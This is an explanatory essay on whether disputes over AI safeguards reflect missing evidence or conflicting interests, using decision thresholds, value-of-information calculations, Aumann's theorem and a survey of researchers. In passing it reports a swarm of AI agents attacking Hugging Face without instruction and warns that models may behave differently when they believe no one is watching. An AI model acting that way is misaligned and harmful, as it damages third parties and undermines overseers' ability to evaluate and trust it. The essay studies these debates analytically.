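# Disagreement about AI risk: missing information or divergent interests

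## Two kinds of disagreement about AI safeguards

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is and what to do about it. The dangers they discuss range from large cyberattacks by AI systems that nobody controls to human extinction. A safeguard is any measure to lower such risks, from testing a model before release to halting development. Advocates argue for stronger safeguards because they think the risk is severe. Sceptics doubt the risk, or doubt that a given safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. When the other side refuses a safeguard, an advocate's sensible next step depends on why they refused, and in particular on whether better evidence would have changed their decision.

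One such refusal came in September 2026, when President Donald Trump rejected a proposal that AI companies slow the rate at which their models improve, so that work on safety has time to catch up. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed it. Two developments that summer had convinced Amodei. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax", as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

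Trump rejected a slowdown and binding rules for companies, but he accepted voluntary safeguards. On 29 September he hosted the industry's leaders at the White House, and he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

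Advocates explain a refusal like this in two ways. The first is that the president and his advisers may not know enough. Amodei writes for such readers, granting that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and cost little, then explaining why a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. The second is that they may not want to act. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) takes this view, arguing that industry insiders and political groups promote the case against regulation for their own motives, and that their arguments have gained ground in the White House.

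An episode from August gives Johnston's view some support. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had drafted a plan for a self-regulatory body for AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other technology executives called Trump to object, and the plan stalled. Wired reported this from unnamed sources, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed it in *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026). But the executives could have persuaded Trump with arguments or pressured him, and we can't tell which from this episode.

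An informational disagreement about an AI safeguard would end if both sides had the same evidence and understood it. An interest disagreement would remain even then, because the sides gain and lose different things or value them differently. Under the full-information test, a disagreement rests on interests if the actor rejecting the safeguard would still reject it knowing everything relevant that can be known. Otherwise, it is informational.

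Trump's statements suggest both kinds of disagreement. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world" is a prediction that can be tested against evidence. In the same week, he said he wanted to keep America's lead over China and praised data centers because they "make states wealthy", calling them "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*. If someone persuaded him of Amodei's forecast that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, he would have to give up all or most of his prediction. He could still want to stay ahead of China, and he might still think the wealth worth the danger.

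Sacks's reply is harder to classify, because it hardly addresses the size of the risk. If the unreleased models are frightening enough, he told the companies, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Amodei holds that one company slowing alone would not be enough, and that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Lawyers and economists could do much to settle both points. Someone can know a lot about a danger and still be badly informed about why a particular safeguard is necessary.

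### Four things that "interest" can mean

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, traced Trump's enthusiasm for AI to a race with China that America is winning, a building boom, a rising stock market, technology leaders competing for his attention, and an expert class telling him no. People commonly call all of these interests, but evidence affects them quite differently.

Money and power are the clearest examples of divergent interests. Jensen Huang, who runs the leading AI chip designer Nvidia, calls the risks overblown. A slowdown would presumably reduce Nvidia's sales whether or not the risks are real, and no discovery about AI would change who receives that revenue. But evidence can change what a company believes is in its interest. Sacks pointed out that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and a company that came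 to expect such losses would have a selfish reason for caution. The strength of that reason depends largely on the private stake, meaning the part of a loss or gain that falls on the actor who decides. If most of the damage from an accident would fall on strangers, a company has little selfish reason to pay for prevention, even if it knows exactly what the damage would be.

A company or state exposed to rivals may want restraint and still refuse to go first, because it fears a competitor will use the time to gain ground. Proof that AI is dangerous does little to reduce this fear, and could increase it by also showing how powerful AI has become. Evidence about the competitor is more relevant. This is why Amodei puts so much weight on letting outside evaluators work inside each company, where they could verify that a company that promised to slow down had done so.

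Disagreements about moral values are the hardest to resolve with evidence, because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk to future generations is acceptable in exchange for earlier cures. Argument sometimes changes people's values, but measuring the risk does not change them alone.

Group loyalty can also lead people to doubt AI risk. Basu describes Trump listing AI warnings with climate change and the Russia investigation as "hoaxes", and accusing Democrats of stoking the panic. For supporters who follow his lead, doubting AI risk becomes part of belonging to the group. This kind of loyalty mostly affects whose evidence people will listen to. A loyal supporter who took in all the evidence might well change their mind, so the full-information test would class the disagreement as informational, even if that supporter would never listen to a report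 from Anthropic or a Democrat. They might listen to someone else. Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate, said that September that "we must slow down development of AI", as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, and Republican voters could agree with him without changing sides.

### Mistake theory and conflict theory

The blogger Scott Alexander had already drawn this contrast for politics as a whole in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), taking the idea from a commenter on his blog. Academic sociology has an older, related distinction, according to *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

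In Alexander's account, a mistake theorist treats politics like medicine. The state is ill, the parties are doctors arguing over the diagnosis, and open debate matters because it is how they find the right treatment. A conflict theorist treats politics as war between blocs with different interests. Debate has a minor clarifying role, as when an employee argues with a boss over a raise. Both know they are on opposite sides, and the outcome depends mainly on how much power each has. Mistake theorists therefore want more research and smarter officials, while conflict theorists want unions, protests and high voter turnout.

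Alexander also split each theory into an easy and a hard version. Easy mistake theory holds that stupid people ignore plain evidence. Hard mistake theory holds that the question is complicated and nobody has yet collected enough evidence, as with minimum wages, where studies conflict. In easy conflict theory, villains want evil things, while in hard conflict theory, people have understandable but conflicting views of a good society. Much of the public quarrel of September 2026, with its talk of hoaxes and plots, fit the easy versions. The hard versions fit the questions that divide well-informed people, such as how long it would take to make a system safe if its abilities far exceeded those of humans.

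Alexander thought conflict theory was probably the less helpful view in general, but he allowed that each theory could be true in parts and admitted to being less sure than before. The Forum entry includes an argument for conflict theory, which is that for most of history the large gains came from overruling people who profited from the existing order, and that progressive taxation may exist only because people fought for it. Both theories describe a general outlook, whereas the full-information test applies to one actor and one safeguard, so someone who leans towards mistake theory can still conclude that a particular refusal comes from the actor's interests.

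Writers on AI safety have used both explanations. Some apply mistake theory to the companies, arguing that nobody wants to die, so leaders who understood the danger would stop. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defends the companies' good faith against commentators who explain their warnings as a scheme to raise share prices or win rules that shut out competitors. He points out that Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that Amodei's worry is sincere, but weaker evidence of how he weighs it now that he runs a company.

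People on every side use conflict theory. Johnston applies it to the opponents of regulation, but concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism too. Williams (2026) applies it to advocates in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the early work on AI risk, has grown too close to the AI companies. Sacks blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Since each side can attribute the others' views to money, doing so does not help anyone decide who is right about the risk.

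### What advocates ask of companies, governments and publics

Whether an actor refuses depends a good deal on what advocates have asked it to accept, and they ask different things of three audiences.

Advocates of safeguards want access and time from companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. It also suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a markedly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic has let evaluators in without waiting for its competitors and will experiment with a 14-day waiting period. These demands are modest by some advocates' standards. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation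 of AI research by about two months and the 14-day version by about two weeks, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause. A company could accept the waiting period but refuse the pause without changing its beliefs about the risk.

Governments would have to restrain their own industries and bargain with their rivals. The September draft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have let the Commerce Department place auditors inside AI companies and stop work on a model that posed a catastrophic risk, according to 凤凰网. Abroad, the first reactions to the slowdown were cool. Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Yet ten days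 later, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found the Trump administration almost alone in opposing ground rules and contrasted it even with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Amodei has since applauded the White House, despite its rejection of a slowdown, for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

If AI development slowed, the public would wait longer for new medicines and economic growth, and their country would perhaps lose its lead. Many say they would accept this. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% of the American electorate favoured slowing AI development to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us." But advocates also need people to base their votes on the issue, and AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues. People can tell a pollster they favour a slowdown without giving anything up,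 so the ranking may be the better guide to what they would do.

### A builder who calls the risk grave

Amodei doesn't fit neatly under either label. He calls the risks serious and says AI has reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but he continues to build it. In November he wrote that pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

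Part of this disagreement is factual and concerns how hard the research is. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The point about authoritarian states, however, concerns rivals, and here Lifland is closer to Amodei than the word "pause" suggests. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland too would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing.

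Anthropic also has a financial interest, since it sells the models in question. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That may be true, but the promise to stop depends on a judgement that he and his colleagues would make, with a large private stake in the answer. He therefore has at least two reasons for refusing a pause, a belief about the research and a fear of rivals, and possibly a financial one. He might still refuse if any one of them were removed.

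Nobody can run the full-information test as an experiment, either, because the evidence that would settle whether people can control superintelligent AI does not exist yet. Some of it may also be getting harder to collect. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe no one is watching. Given the current science of risk assessment, Lifland expects contested judgement calls over which models to block.

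Nobody yet knows whether such systems can be made safe, so judging what a "fully informed" actor would do means supposing an answer and working out what would follow. Would opponents of a pause accept one if it turned out that nobody could make the systems safe, and would advocates drop their demand if the systems turned out to be controllable? Amodei has publicly given his conditional answer. In the remarks that Garekar and Basu collected, Trump named no finding that would change his mind. This may mean that none would, or only that no reporter asked him.

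## When new evidence changes a decision

Someone can learn that AI is more dangerous than they thought and still reject a safeguard they had rejected before. The new evidence changes their decision only if it raises their estimate of the danger to the level at which they would act. That level depends on how much they stand to lose from the danger, what they would have to give up for the safeguard, and how well they think it works.

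### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the actor does nothing, and L the loss the actor itself would bear. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of p × L. A safeguard removes a share r of the risk and costs c. An actor that adopts it pays c for certain and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. Adopting is the better choice when the loss it can expect to avoid exceeds the cost:

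p × r × L > c

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the decision threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which the actor prefers to adopt the safeguard:

threshold = c / (r × L)

L and c can be in any unit, provided it is the same one. The figures below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Actor | L | c | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1% |
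| A cautious government | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 10% |
| A firm | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 40% |
| The same firm, if rivals carry on | 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 400% |

The government counts the whole of society's loss but expects to give up ten times as much for the safeguard, perhaps in slower growth or a smaller lead over another country. The firm bears only a tenth of the loss, since its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If the firm's rivals carry on without the safeguard, r falls to 0.05, because the catastrophe could start with one of them.

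Suppose new evidence raises everyone's estimate of p from 2% to 30%. This fifteenfold rise changes only one of the four decisions, the government's. Its avoided loss goes from 10 to 150, against a cost of 50, so it now wants the safeguard. Society wanted the safeguard already, since at 2% it avoids an expected loss of 10 at a cost of 5. The firm still refuses, because it would spend 20 to avoid a loss of 15. If its rivals carry on, it would avoid a loss of only 1.5. Its threshold in that case is 400%, so it would refuse even if catastrophe were certain, because it would be spending 20 to avoid a loss of 5.

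No evidence about p can persuade the firm with unrestrained rivals, so its refusal rests on interests for as long as the rivals carry on. The firm with a 40% threshold is a harder case for the full-information test, because the answer depends on how high p would go if everyone knew everything that can be known. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that comes from imprecise measurement from uncertainty about how events will unfold. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already settled, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements, which later observations improved. When an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about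 how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, as the same kind of risk as the asteroid. If they are right, full information would move p close to zero or 100%, so a firm that refuses at 30% lacks information. If the danger depends more on chance and on how people behave, p might stay at 30% even with all the evidence, and the firm would be refusing with full knowledge of the risk.

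The firm's decision can also change without new evidence about the danger. If courts made the firm liable for more of the damage, so that its own loss rose from 100 to 500, its threshold would fall from 40% to 8%. A rule that bound both the firm and its rivals would restore r to 0.5.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much an actor expects a piece of evidence to improve its decision. Suppose someone offers the cautious government, which has a threshold of 10% and an estimate of 2%, a test of whether developers can control their most advanced models. The government thinks there is a 10% chance of an alarming result, which would raise its estimate to 15%. A reassuring result would lower its estimate to about 0.56%.

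Without the test, the government refuses the safeguard. It would also refuse after a reassuring result, so in that case the test makes no difference. After an alarming result it would adopt the safeguard, avoiding an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 75 at a cost of 50. The value of the test is that gain multiplied by the chance of getting it:

0.1 × (75 − 50) = 2.5

The government should therefore pay up to 2.5 for the test. If the most alarming result could raise its estimate only to 8%, it would refuse the safeguard whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing to it, even if researchers found the result interesting. The original test is also worth nothing to the firm with a 40% threshold, because 15% is well below that threshold.

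The test is useful to society, whose threshold is 1%, but for the opposite reason. Society wants the safeguard at 2%, and a reassuring result would let it drop a measure that costs 5 and would then avoid an expected loss of only about 2.8. That possibility makes the test worth about 2 to society. An advocate who would keep demanding the safeguard whatever the result gains nothing from the test except a chance of persuading other people.

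A more informative test is worth at least as much to any decision-maker as a less informative one. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) traces this 1950s result to the statistician David Blackwell. But the more informative test can still be worth nothing to an actor far from its threshold.

Some safeguards are valuable partly for the evidence they produce. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends judging every AI policy partly on this basis. In the example, a testing requirement that costs the government less than 2.5 is worth having even if the testing never prevents an accident. This may be one reason people who reject limits on AI development often accept testing and disclosure.

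### Who expects evidence to change whose mind

The average of the government's two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 0.56% = 2%, the same as its original estimate. People who update their beliefs consistently by the rules of probability can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. If a sceptic at 2% expected further research to bring them to 5% on average, they would already have reason to be at 5%. A consistent sceptic can still expect to change their mind, and can even think a small fall is much more likely than a large rise, as the government does.

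Kartik and colleagues proved that when two Bayesian reasoners start from different beliefs, each expects new evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own view. An advocate can therefore expect this of a sceptic. The result always holds for a question with two possible answers. With more answers, it requires some conditions on how the two sets of beliefs and the possible evidence are related.

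The figures for the government's test, for example, imply that it gives an alarming result 75% of the time if the danger is real and about 9% of the time if it isn't. An advocate who thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real therefore expects an alarming result with 29% probability, compared with 10% for the sceptic. The advocate expects the test to raise the sceptic's estimate of the danger from 2% to 4.7% on average, while the sceptic expects it to lower the advocate's from 30% to about 17%. Both therefore have a reason to want the test, but the advocate is taking a risk, because they see a 71% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower the sceptic's estimate to 0.56%.

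Both also expect the gap between them to shrink on average, though a particular result can widen it. An alarming result would raise the sceptic's estimate to 15% and the advocate's to 79%, widening the gap from 28 percentage points to 64. It would also take the sceptical government past its threshold, so the two would agree about the safeguard, as the advocate wanted, even though they disagreed more about the danger.

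All this assumes that the sceptic trusts the test. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models someone who gives some weight to the possibility that a source's results come from a process other than the one described. This person still expects their estimate to stay the same on average. But if the source is in fact reliable, their average estimate can drift away from where it began. Depending on what they suspect, the drift may always be towards one answer, or it may reinforce the view they already leaned towards.

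Suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that an AI company would announce an alarming result whatever it found. An alarming result then raises the government's estimate only to 3.2%. A reassuring one still lowers it to 0.56%, because a company set on causing alarm would not have published it. If the company is honest, an advocate who knows this should expect the test to lower the government's estimate from 2% to 1.3% on average. Neither result would bring the estimate close to 10%, so the test is worth nothing to the government. Someone who regards the companies' warnings as a hoax is roughly in this position, and a better experiment from the same companies would do little to change that. The same experiment run by an evaluator the government trusted would be worth the full 2.5.

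People can also accept the same result but disagree about what it means. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observed that the AI safety community had largely treated the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They offered their account as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

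A striking event is not evidence for one view over another if both predicted it. In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with Lifland and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically once AI automates AI research. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts soon on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. High scores on those benchmarks therefore give neither camp much reason to change its view, although they may surprise everyone else.

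*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that interest in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* surged after the release of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that disappointed many people. It suggests that readers whom one release nudged towards the essay's thesis might not have understood it. It also says that contradictory worldviews, its own included, can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. That is a reason to doubt that the next model will settle the disagreement.

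### Disagreement over whether safeguards work

So far only p has changed, but r and c are also matters of belief. Suppose the cautious government accepts that p is 30% but thinks the safeguard would remove only a tenth of the risk. It refuses because it would avoid an expected loss of 30 at a cost of 50. Its threshold for p is now 50%. More evidence of danger might eventually persuade it, but evidence that the safeguard is effective would persuade it sooner. If the government thinks the safeguard would make things worse, r is negative and every rise in p gives it a further reason to refuse, so an advocate who presents more evidence of danger will strengthen its opposition.

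Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view about one family of safeguards. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, because people and organizations take time to change how they work. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026, in a talk he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). They are sceptical of nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, export controls on chips, or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

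*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that nonproliferation would achieve little. Many organizations share their code and training methods, the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck. According to the paper, the best models lead publicly available ones by "at most a few months, not years." Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict more and more of what people can publish and use.

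They also think nonproliferation could add to the danger. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same one, and a single flaw will expose them all, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that safety research needs. A country that relied on restricting access would also be badly prepared if a model leaked.

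Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A model may receive the same request for a persuasive email from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials. They point out that free automated tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and that defenders make good use of them.

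Much of resilience works by reducing L, which raises the threshold for adopting a safeguard. If better defences halved the government's loss from 1,000 to 500, its threshold for the original safeguard would double to 20%. A sceptic who expects society to adapt well can therefore consistently demand more evidence before accepting restrictions, even if they agree with the advocate about p.

The case against nonproliferation is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who can't get the best model can use a slightly older one, so limiting access delays attacks only briefly. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and a rule about how companies test their most capable systems would have applied to them directly. The value of a few months' delay also depends on how people use it. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that evaluations before release, done well,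 could give defenders time to prepare. Amodei expects safety researchers to use the time well. Whether he is right is partly a factual question, so some of the dispute over r is informational.

In their joint statement, the two camps agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should regularly evaluate advanced systems, and governments need more technical expertise. They also agreed that no one should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, and that a rapid rise in AI abilities out of public view would be dangerous. These measures impose fairly small burdens, and some of them mainly produce evidence, so even an actor with a low estimate of p or r might support them.

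The two camps disagreed about what they called strong AGI, artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan think that controls other than alignment will help manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* camp accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. So the two sides' estimates of r differ mainly at levels of ability that no AI had reached when they wrote.

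In the joint statement, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that their normal-technology view would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. In his July talk, Narayanan said the framework held "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. He took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it."

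Their opinion of restrictions has changed little. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization and wrote that resilience, the most neglected defence, "must become central". They criticized both AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for neglecting the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects on society. They argued that this neglect leads those opponents to rely mainly on slowing the technology itself.

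Kapoor and colleagues plan to look for evidence that would prove them wrong by repeatedly testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is useful evidence about agents working alone, but it could miss the change that worries Amodei. AI can greatly speed up a company's research well before it can write a good paper unaided, by doing the parts with easily checked answers, where Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge rapid progress. Measuring how much faster the companies are moving would be harder but more likely to change a decision.

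### Where the formula fits badly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the kind of calculation used in this section. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They consider the costs and benefits of each policy just as uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear even whether an effect would be positive or negative.

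This is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise p. But to make a decision, a government only has to judge which side of the threshold p falls on. If it can only say that p is between 0.1% and 30%, it can still reject a safeguard with a threshold of 40% and accept one with a threshold of 0.05%. The range doesn't settle the decision when the threshold lies inside it, as 10% does. The government could then average the extremes, which gives about 15% with equal weights, and adopt the safeguard. It could also plan for the worst case, or wait for better grounds to decide. New evidence would affect its decision differently under each of these three approaches.

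Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This is sensible advice about patching hospital software, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to pause AI development, because either pausing or refusing to pause could turn out to be a grave mistake. Their own recommendations cautiously include promoting open models, which they concede could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It is hard to see how anyone could recommend this without believing that such a system is fairly unlikely to arrive soon, even if they don't give a probability.

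Committees cause a different problem because their members can have different thresholds. If three officials have thresholds of 1%, 10% and 40%, and all accept that p is 30%, the safeguard passes under majority rule. If each official has a veto, it fails, and only evidence that persuades the most reluctant one can change the result. Kapoor and Narayanan say that decades of accumulating veto points have weakened the American government in this way. They noted in May 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps favoured, such as transparency and auditing. They think this also makes drastic measures more tempting, since a president can impose some of them alone while resilience needs many bodies to cooperate. More evidence about AI would therefore not necessarily lead to the adoption of a safeguard, even if most of the people involved wanted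 it.

Some people don't weigh expected losses at all. If someone counts human extinction as an infinite loss, their threshold is zero, and any safeguard with the slightest chance of helping is worth any finite loss. Others treat liberty as a limit on what governments may do. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill were companies protecting their interests, but that many of the scholars and advocates of progress who also opposed it thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. On this view, a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

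Such an objector has no threshold for p in the ordinary sense, but evidence can still change their mind. They object to restrictions that rest on contested forecasts, so a higher forecast from the same experts would make little difference. A documented accident that reasonable people could not dispute might matter a great deal, even if it didn't change the experts' estimate of p.

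## What AI experts disagree about, and how far debate moves them

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", at 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it below 1%. Field (2025) cites both estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to show how far apart experts are. Many researchers fall in between. In the largest survey of the field, roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

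Even if LeCun and Yampolskiy applied the same decision threshold, they would make opposite choices about almost any safeguard. Yet both know the technology and can read the same papers. If they disagree only because each has seen evidence the other has missed, sharing that evidence should bring their views closer.

### When rational people cannot agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal. A person's prior is the probability they give an event before seeing any private evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people meet this condition if they tell each other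 their estimates and trust each other.

The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what the two people commonly know. The first person's private evidence divides these situations into groups, one for each thing that person might have observed. If it is common knowledge that this person's posterior is 30%, the event must have a probability of 30% within every group, and therefore 30% across all the situations. If the second person's posterior were 20%, the same reasoning would give the event a probability of 20% across the same situations. With a shared prior, the event can't have two different probabilities across the same situations, so the posteriors can't differ.

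Aumann illustrated this with a coin that might be biased. Two people start by thinking every degree of bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. The one who sees heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they had each made four tosses, one getting three heads and the other getting one, they would have announced the same 2/3 and 1/3. Neither would know how many tosses the other's estimate was based on, and each might give more weight to their own. But if they kept announcing their revised estimates, they would eventually agree.

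Two people can know each other's figures and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and the event happens in A and D. Ann can tell only whether the true situation is among the first two or the last two. Bob can tell only whether it is D. If it is A, Ann gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. They still differ because Bob can't rule out C, and in C Ann would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1.

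If they state their figures in turn, they reach the same estimate. When Bob says 1/3, he rules out D for both of them. In C, Ann would now know that the event had not happened and would say 0. Instead she repeats her estimate of 1/2, which gives Bob new information. He can now rule out C, so he moves to 1/2 as well.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives two reasons to doubt that Aumann's theorem applies to real disagreements. People may not share a prior, and it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. The public quarrel over AI, with its talk of hoaxes, lacks the trust that the theorem's conditions require.

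Researchers who respect each other come closer to meeting the condition of trust, so when they disagree, different priors are a more likely cause. With the coin, it seems natural to start by treating every bias as equally likely, but there is no such natural starting point for AI. Two people who know the same history can still start with different priors. One may start from how rarely a new technology has killed a large share of humanity, and the other from what happened to other species when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

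The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information should never assign different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He did not think this objection was conclusive, because each might believe the other makes systematic errors in reasoning.

Different priors also complicate the full-information test, because two people could share all existing evidence, have no conflicting interests, and still disagree about a safeguard. Their disagreement would usually count as informational, since enough evidence outweighs almost any prior. But some of that evidence may not exist yet, in which case neither person can give it to the other.

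### Whether sceptical experts know the arguments

Some experts may be sceptical of AI risk because they haven't seen the existing arguments, rather than because of their priors. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how familiar they were with eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

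The respondents' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

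Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. Although 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% knew at most its name. It refers to the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.) Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

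Another term was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. This difference is larger, but only about 25 people knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But scepticism could just as easily cause the unfamiliarity, since people who worry about AI read about it, while those who find the worry far-fetched have little reason to learn the vocabulary of the research.

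The correlation could also result from who responded. About 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also attended. They know the terms because of their work, and they were far more worried than the other respondents. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in safety may have been the most likely to do so.

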